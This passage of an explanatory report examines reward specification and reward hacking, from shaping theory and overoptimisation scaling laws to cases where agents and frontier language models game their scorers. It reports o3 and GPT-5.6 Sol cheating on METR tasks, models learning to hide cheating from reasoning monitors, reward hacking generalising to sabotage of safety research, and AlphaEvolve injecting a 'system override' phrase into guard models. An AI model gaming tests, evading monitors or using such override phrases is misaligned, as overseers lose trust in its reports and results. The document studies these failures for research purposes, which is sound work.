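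Ordinary goals can break the other conditions too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable values. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy, and doesn't regard them as equal, breaks condition 1.

A limit on an average can break condition 3. Suppose a delivery company wants the highest expected profit with expected emissions of no more than 10 tonnes. Plan A earns 2 and emits 10 tonnes, plan B earns 3 and emits 11, and plan C earns nothing and emits 9. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But a coin flip between B and C earns 1.5 and emits 10 tonnes on average, which is allowed, while a coin flip between A and C earns only 1, so the company now prefers the option that includes B. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case. No Markov reward can express such a ranking, so the designer would have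 to impose the limit separately.

Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds the reward from any ranking that meets all five conditions. But the ranking has to cover histories that nobody has imagined, so a designer can know that a reward exists without knowing what it is.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. Abel and Ho think researchers have explored only a few of the ways to connect rewards to preferences. In recent work, for example, an agent can track a running total, so it can aim to keep a quantity within a range instead of maximizing it.

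### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

A reward that expresses the goal correctly may still give a search no guidance toward it. Abel and colleagues distinguish between a reward that defines the task and "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add the bread crumbs without changing the best policy, using a method called potential-based shaping.

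The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so it changes the return of every policy equally and the best policy stays the best.

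Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for every step towards a refrigerator, with no discounting. The robot could step back and forth forever, getting 1 each time it moved forward. If the reward is instead the change in a potential, defined as minus the distance to the refrigerator, each step back gives a reward of -1, so going back and forth adds up to zero.

The guess can be wrong. If a wall stands in the way, a potential based on straight-line distance will draw the robot to the wall and slow its learning. The best policy is still to go around the wall, so a bad guess may waste time but doesn't change the goal. Exploration bonuses generally lack this guarantee, and an agent may do best by collecting the bonus, like the Pokémon player that stood watching animated water. Shaping doesn't correct a bad reward, so if the original reward favours an exploit, the shaped one does too.

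### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

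Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy while making things worse. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Take three policies for medical research and a proxy that pays only for a cure. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: find a cure | 10 | 1 |
| B: find a treatment for the symptoms | 6 | 0 |
| C: find nothing | 0 | 0 |
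| Coin flip between A and C | 5 | 0.5 |

If only A, B and C are possible, the proxy is unhackable, because it scores B and C the same but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. Adding the coin flip makes it hackable, because the proxy ranks the coin flip above B and the true reward ranks it below. So a simple pass-or-fail test can push a search towards long shots and away from reliable partial success.

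Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxy rewards are almost unavoidable. If a system may use any policy, including those that choose actions randomly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards values all policies equally.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

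where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. Imagine a map on which each point is a policy. Each reward then has straight, parallel contour lines, like a tilted plane. If the two planes tilt in different directions, there is always a way to walk uphill on one and downhill on the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because even a small patch of the map has room for such a walk.

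For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although a robot can earn the maximum reward without ever cleaning the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together.

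Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as less strict, because it covers only cases where maximising the proxy leads to a worse result than the base policy. By that standard, researchers who already have treatment B would gain from a search that found the cure, but lose from one that stopped at the coin flip.

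Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or stop relying on reward maximisation. They suggest training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before anyone uses it. Tight limits would defeat part of the purpose of a system meant to explore freely, so such a system needs more validation after training.

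People often call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. A measure tends to become a worse guide once someone optimises it. Part of the cause is luck. Suppose the true quality of each candidate comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds random error with the same distribution. On average, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has a score of 2.2 and a true quality of 1.1, while the best-scoring of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a true quality of 2.3. More searching still finds better candidates, but the gap between their scores and their true quality grows.

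In the driving example, by contrast, more searching makes the result worse because the proxy leaves out accidents. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showing that, under certain economic assumptions, maximising a reward that covers only some of the things people care about can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

### Where could such a reward come from?

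Researchers have proposed several ways to supply a reward without describing the solution. Each requires people to know something else in advance.

| Source of the reward | What people must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Measured outcomes, adjusted by user feedback | Which measurements reflect the goal, and when to complain |
| Human comparisons | Which of two results is better |
| Inverse reward design | The range of goals they might have meant |
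| Written criteria that a model scores | What a good result has to include |

Silver and Sutton favour rewards based on measured outcomes, such as costs, exam results and energy consumption. A plan can then earn a high reward even if every expert would have rejected it in advance. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward that suits the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user reported being.

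Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe goals, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Satisfaction reports don't solve the problem, because a capable enough agent could pressure the user into giving good ones. Byrnes says that adjusting the combination of measurements won't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

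Byrnes also points out that an agent plans using a learned estimate of future reward, not the reward itself, and the estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Training corrects the estimate after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself somewhere its developers can't reach. Designers usually train an agent, see what goes wrong and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, until agents can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

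Silver said on a podcast that a system that aimed at human well-being would notice people's distress and change course, though he didn't claim to have the answers. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton's essay makes similar claims, including that agents that act in the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and that slow steps such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress.

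Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different agents. Feedback can correct harm that a user notices in time, and an agent that can only send messages has few ways to control its user. Byrnes's examples require an agent that can influence the person or instrument that supplies its reward. More search was safe for AlphaGo because nothing it did on the board could change the rules. Byrnes doesn't prove that every combination of measurements is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton don't identify one that would stay safe with a very capable agent.

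Human comparisons avoid the need to choose measurements. People look at pairs of results and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model $r$ to predict their choices, usually with

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If A's reward is higher by 2, people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. People can use this method for results they couldn't produce themselves, but they have to be able to recognise quality. A reward learned from the observers who took Move 37 for a mistake would have discouraged it, whereas a reward for winning did not. People's standards also shift. Abel and colleagues cite a finding that the rewards people give tend to depend on how the learner behaves overall, so a teacher may praise a beginner for something they would find disappointing from an expert.

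In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted. If $\tilde R$ is the stated reward, $R$ a possible true reward and $E$ the environment the designer had in mind, the agent calculates

$$P(R\mid\tilde R,E)\propto P(\tilde R\mid R,E)\,P(R).$$

A designer who writes a reward for a world $E$ of grass and paths has no reason to mention lava. An agent that takes the reward literally will treat lava as harmless. An agent that uses the formula remains uncertain about lava, because the reward would have worked just as well in $E$ whatever lava was worth. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent chance to lava having a reward of −100, and a shortcut across the lava adds 5. Taking the shortcut would lose 5 on average, so the agent goes around.

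This kind of caution makes sense for a household robot but could stop a system from exploring, because every discovery lies somewhere the designer didn't consider. The agent could ask a person instead. In this example, a reliable answer is worth up to 4.5, because it would let the agent save 5 nine times in ten. But questions about lava are easier to answer than questions about an idea no one has had before. The designer also has to supply $P(R)$, and the agent can't account for a concern that every reward on the list leaves out.

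Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models with rubric rewards. An expert, or another model, writes a list of criteria, and a language model checks which ones each answer meets. A simple rubric reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. For a proposed experiment, a clear prediction might have a weight of 3, a control group 3 and a cost estimate 1. A proposal without a control group would score 4/7. The author of the rubric doesn't need to know what the experiment will find, but does need to know what makes an experiment good. A proposal could meet all three criteria and still ask a pointless question.

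In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that specification failures will return in future systems because their reward functions will be written in code instead of ordinary language. Rubrics partly avoid this, since a language model can interpret "don't endanger the patients" much as a person would. But the model's score is still a proxy, and training can favour answers that persuade the model they meet the criteria without meeting them.

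CODE-SHARP combines written criteria for new game skills with a practical test. Bornemann and colleagues also use its language model to revise skills that the agent often fails. The model changes a skill's conditions or the earlier skills it depends on, and the system keeps the revision if the success rate rises. But each skill's reward program defines success, so if that program is wrong, a higher success rate may only mean that the agent has become better at the wrong thing.

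## How do systems exploit the rewards they are given?

Researchers have compiled several collections of examples of systems getting better at the wrong thing. Joel Lehman and colleagues drew an early one, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), from stories that people who simulate evolution had mostly told only to one another. Researchers who found evolving creatures exploiting a bug usually fixed it and reran the experiment instead of publishing what they had seen.

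Dharna and colleagues retell one of these stories. In 2001 Wilke and colleagues were studying programs that copy themselves and mutate. They wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up the copying, so they tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. This didn't require them to understand the test, because programs that happened to slow down there survived and passed the behaviour on to their descendants.

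Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare such behaviour to that of a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. They add that it isn't always a problem. If an experiment is meant to test whether a learning algorithm can master Atari games, an agent that finds a loophole shows that the algorithm is working, but the same ingenuity is a problem when someone actually wants a robot to stack bricks.

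Dharna and colleagues wrote *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to Lehman's collection. It has 26 cases, 16 of which include new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. Because it favours surprising cases, it is good evidence of how varied exploits can be but provides little evidence of how often they occur.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues sort the exploits by their cause. Sometimes the agent stays within the intended rules, but the score measures the wrong thing. In other cases the score is reasonable, but a bug or a missing rule lets the agent earn it in a way the designers thought impossible.

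In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish ahead of the other boats and also get points for hitting targets along the course. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on the game's score in 2016, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players'.

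Without the lagoon, the agent would probably have had to race under the same scoring rule. So a designer can't tell whether a reward is safe without also looking at the environment. An agent that earns points for collecting objects along a path will follow the path if each object can be collected only once, but may stay in one place if the objects reappear.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded agents in StarCraft II, a game of battles between armies, for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that recover over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. Potential-based shaping would have removed this incentive, because the agents would have lost as much reward while the shields recovered as they gained by damaging them.

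In other StarCraft experiments, the rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents leaving the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in player, which was fairly good, then took over and won the battles.

Dharna and colleagues class this case as a flawed environment because Samvelyan's team changed what happened at the boundary. They say they would have classed it as a flawed score if the team had instead penalised agents for leaving. The categories are therefore more useful for deciding what to repair than for describing what the agent did. Other flawed scores include the bonus that kept the Pokémon player watching animated water, and a version of PAIRED in which the task-setter made tasks easy for one agent and hard for the other.

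An environment can also be flawed because it is only an approximation. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation to avoid fireballs. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, and sometimes made a fireball fade as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Any plan to replace slow experiments with a learned simulation risks the same problem, because the search will favour solutions that score well because of the simulation's errors.

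Systems tested on real hardware can't exploit simulation errors, but they can exploit their physical surroundings. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to keep time. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score even though its output was unstable. It was working as a radio receiver, with its wiring acting as an antenna that picked up signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough to score well over the two-thousandths of a second that the test lasted.

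Systems that make real discoveries also find exploits. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the system once found the correct answer to a problem in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

### An exploit that weaker agents missed

NetHack is a text-based dungeon exploration game. In one standard task, an agent has to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. To get there, the agent must fight, manage its supplies and survive for a long time, and earlier methods often failed.

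In 2024, Martin Klissarov and colleagues tried a new kind of exploration bonus in NetHack. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game, then trained an agent on that reward. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which no earlier method had managed, and the researchers then examined how it was playing.

The agent stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle, and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen looks like a random monster that changes at each step. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check used only what was shown on the screen, so it recorded that the agent had reached the Oracle.

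Earlier agents had played in the same environment with the same faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that their agent found the exploit because the language model's guidance made it better at exploring, and so more likely to come across rare parts of the game. If they are right, a test may have gone unexploited only because no system capable enough has tried it.

### Misleading a judge

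Language models that judge results can be exploited too. Julien Pourcel and colleagues built a system called ACES to create varied programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle that should require a particular set of skills, along with its solution. A second reads the code and labels the skills the puzzle requires, such as working with text or searching a tree. ACES stores the puzzles in a MAP-Elites archive with a place for each combination of skills, and tries to fill as many places as possible.

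In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the archive with only three puzzles. The model that wrote new puzzles began to put a long comment above its code, listing difficult skills the puzzle supposedly required, but the code was a simple script that used none of them. The labelling model copied the skills from the comment into its labels, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers fixed this by giving the labelling model only the code.

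Samvelyan's team had a similar problem with Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored each answer by how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found strange prompts that confused both models, so the second one marked harmless answers as unsafe and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. A judge that compared two answers, instead of scoring one, was harder to exploit.

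### Choosing the highest score also selects for error

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate also favours candidates whose scores happen to be much too high. This effect underlies Goodhart's law, and many of these exploits are an extreme form of it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the score is the true value $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both come from bell curves centred on zero. A candidate with score $s$ then has an average true value of

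$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error in a score has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of any high score reflects the true value. More searching still never makes the result worse on average, though it may improve it only slightly.

Whether a high score reflects a high true value depends on how rare large errors are. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, a high score is far more likely to combine a moderately large true value with a moderately large error than to come from one huge value. With standard deviations of 1, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times more likely to be a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 than a true value of 0 plus an error of 10. If errors instead have a heavier tail, where an error twice as large is only eight times less likely, a true value of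 0 plus an error of 10 is about 33,500 times more likely than an even split. An extremely high score is then almost entirely error, and the candidate that earned it is probably no better than average.

Software bugs can behave like this because they may give a worthless candidate full marks. Suppose the score equals the true value, except that one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug and gets the highest possible score regardless of its quality.

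| Candidates searched | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The score is right 99.9 per cent of the time and guides a search through 100 candidates well, but a search through 10,000 does no better than picking one at random. The winning score still rises as the search grows, so a designer who watches only the score will think the search is improving.

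### Measuring over-optimisation

Learned reward models have errors too. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model to produce text that a reward model rated as positive in mood. The reward model gave especially high scores to weddings, and the GPT model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. It usually changed the subject smoothly, but at least once it ended its story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

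Gao and colleagues measured how this kind of failure develops. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

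One way to optimise is best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model, the same measure of departure that Diplodocus used to stay close to human play. For best-of-$n$ it equals

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

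$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ improves the gold reward by 0.90 at $n=10$. The improvement peaks at 1.25 when $n$ is about 1,400 and drops to 1.16 by $n=60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to 60,000, so they hadn't simply fitted a curve to results they already had.

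The fall rules out the simple bell-curve account, in which more searching never makes the result worse. Either the errors have heavier tails or the proxy fails in some other way on unusual answers. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold reward for a given departure from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

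Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

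Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the original model can't exceed

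$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $M$ reflects the limited number of answers to choose from. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Someone who knew the true value of each relevant answer could at best pick the highest, and the highest of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws grows.

So once $K$ reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimisation brings no more real gain. More data helps, but slowly. Doubling the gain that 1,000 relevant comparisons can support takes about a trillion comparisons, because the logarithm has to be four times as large. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted their results closely.

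This is discouraging for attempts to find superhuman solutions by searching against a fixed record of human preferences. But the bound assumes that people choose what to compare without knowing which answers are good or which prompts will come up. It doesn't apply when developers keep collecting judgements on the search's latest results, or when they use a verifier such as Lean, which can check any number of new candidates.

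### Frontier models that know better

The CoastRunners agent exploited its reward without any concept of a race. METR, an organisation that tests what frontier models can do, found in 2025 that current language models also exploit rewards, even though they can explain what their users want.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer to compare with o3's. o3's code searched for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scorer needed to time the program correctly, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

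Across a large set of software tasks called HCAST, METR detected reward hacking by an early version of o3 in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30 per cent, and on one of those tasks o3 reward hacked in every run. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, which could both suggest an exploit and make it easier. The tasks may also be harder.

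METR then added instructions to one of the tasks and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results, which the next table gives as numbers of runs.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
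| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, differences of two or three could be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who used this kind of exploit, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

The models received no reward for their scores in these tests. METR takes their behaviour as evidence of what they learned to do in training, where exploits probably did earn reward.

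Reward hacking has since become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

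| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, cheats four times and fails four times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success and 33 per cent if the tester discards the runs where it cheated. None of these figures measures how often the model would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measure of Sol's ability.

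Models can also pass some coding benchmarks without solving the problems themselves. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer might reasonably do the same at work, but the benchmark is meant to measure problem-solving, and looking up a solution doesn't show that a model could solve a problem that has no known solution.

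Exploits can also reach systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored.

Learning to exploit rewards may change how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained them to do so. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

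### Does exploitation grow with capability?

In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents of different capability on deliberately flawed proxy rewards. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who had tested only agents below the threshold would have had little warning of the drop. The NetHack agent fits this pattern, since it explored better than other agents and found an exploit they had missed.

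Gao and colleagues got a different result the same year when they optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise faster, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tried only two sizes, and both models could only write answers. Greater ability might matter most when a model can tamper with the scorer, which neither could do.

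Greater ability can even make an agent less likely to exploit its reward. In Minecraft, an agent called VPT learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close its inventory at the right moment. This gave it a useless copy of the item and the reward for crafting it. The agent then got stuck, because it couldn't use a fake crafting table to make better tools. A version trained further on the opening minutes of human games already knew how to craft properly and didn't get stuck this way. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reach the more valuable rewards later on, the exploit loses it more reward than it gains.

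The three comparisons of recent language models that Rogero summarises don't agree either. Cursor found that more capable models generally reward hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench found that more capable models reward hack less. The differences between developers suggest that training matters a good deal, as well as capability. Task difficulty also matters. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, some models that behaved well on standard tasks began to reward hack on harder versions.

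The evidence shows more clearly which exploits models can find than how often they use them. Exploits have become more elaborate as models have improved, from circling a lagoon to extracting hidden source code. A capable model may need exploits less often on easy tasks because it can do the work. But a system that searches for solutions nobody knows will spend most of its time on tasks it can't yet do, where exploits seem most likely.

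### What reduces it

Repairing the test works best, though usually only against an exploit that someone has already found. Pourcel and colleagues hid the comments from their labelling model, and the StarCraft researchers changed the boundary. According to Rogero, the sources he reviewed generally agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit also reduces reward hacking in language models. But repairs don't always work. When the Qwen developers blocked some ways to reach GitHub, a code-sharing site, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

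Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that two other methods help with learned reward models. Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer must score well on all or most of them, or they can deduct points when the reward model is uncertain. Either method makes it harder for an answer to score highly because of a single error, but errors that all the models share can still inflate scores.

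In the study that linked reward hacking to sabotage, Anthropic had more success with what it calls inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns the exploits, but as something permitted rather than as disobedience, and the wider misbehaviour becomes less common. Nobody fully understands why this works. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that the researchers recommend it only alongside other defences.

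METR warns that penalising detected reward hacking also rewards a model for hacking in ways the detector misses. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring that reasoning can help to catch exploits. But when OpenAI researchers used such a monitor as part of the training reward, models learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. METR therefore suggests using detectors to find faults in the scoring program and fixing those faults, without penalising the model.

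METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI could also detect something worse. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid being caught.

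## How can a discovery be told from an exploit?

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had spent years refining the rules that control their coils. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind worked with them to train a neural network to control the coils, using reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalls that the physicists were amazed when the network first succeeded, keeping the plasma stable for two seconds.

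The network did this with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it, and the network then held the plasma without the strain.

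The strategy was as unexpected as Move 37 and satisfied the reward function. It might have been a useful discovery in a reactor built to withstand the strain, but here it was an exploit because the true objective included keeping the reactor intact, a requirement no engineer would have thought to write down. The physicists could tell the difference because they knew about the strain, which the reward function did not include.

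### Surprise and a high score are not enough

A result that looks impossible can still be real. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments and simulated their results, to look for more complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between separate particles. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible matching states, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later he found that the program had reported 10.

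The design might have exploited a fault in the simulator, as the agent did when it made fireballs fade in an imitation of Doom. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, spent days working out what the design did. It arranged the light so that all the photons could have come from either crystal, with the two possibilities in superposition, which gave the photons another way to be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The explanation led Krenn's team to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

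An exploit can even score higher than a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which three doors hide \$0, \$100 and \$110. Of the three guards, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards.

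AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee \$110 if the guards reasoned correctly. But the cheap models playing the guards made reasoning errors, so this strategy earned only \$83 on average. Clearer wording raised that to \$94. AlphaEvolve then told the guards that a system override had suspended their roles and that they must answer truthfully, which earned the full \$110. A designer who looked only at the scores would have kept this trick and discarded the solution to the puzzle.

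### Checks that the search did not optimise

The puzzle was a side experiment in a study of 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. To get results they could trust, Georgiev and colleagues had to deal with a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

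One weakness is checking a condition at only some of the points where it must hold. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at every one of those points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. The next table lists three other weaknesses and how the researchers dealt with them.

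| Task | How a false solution could score well | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
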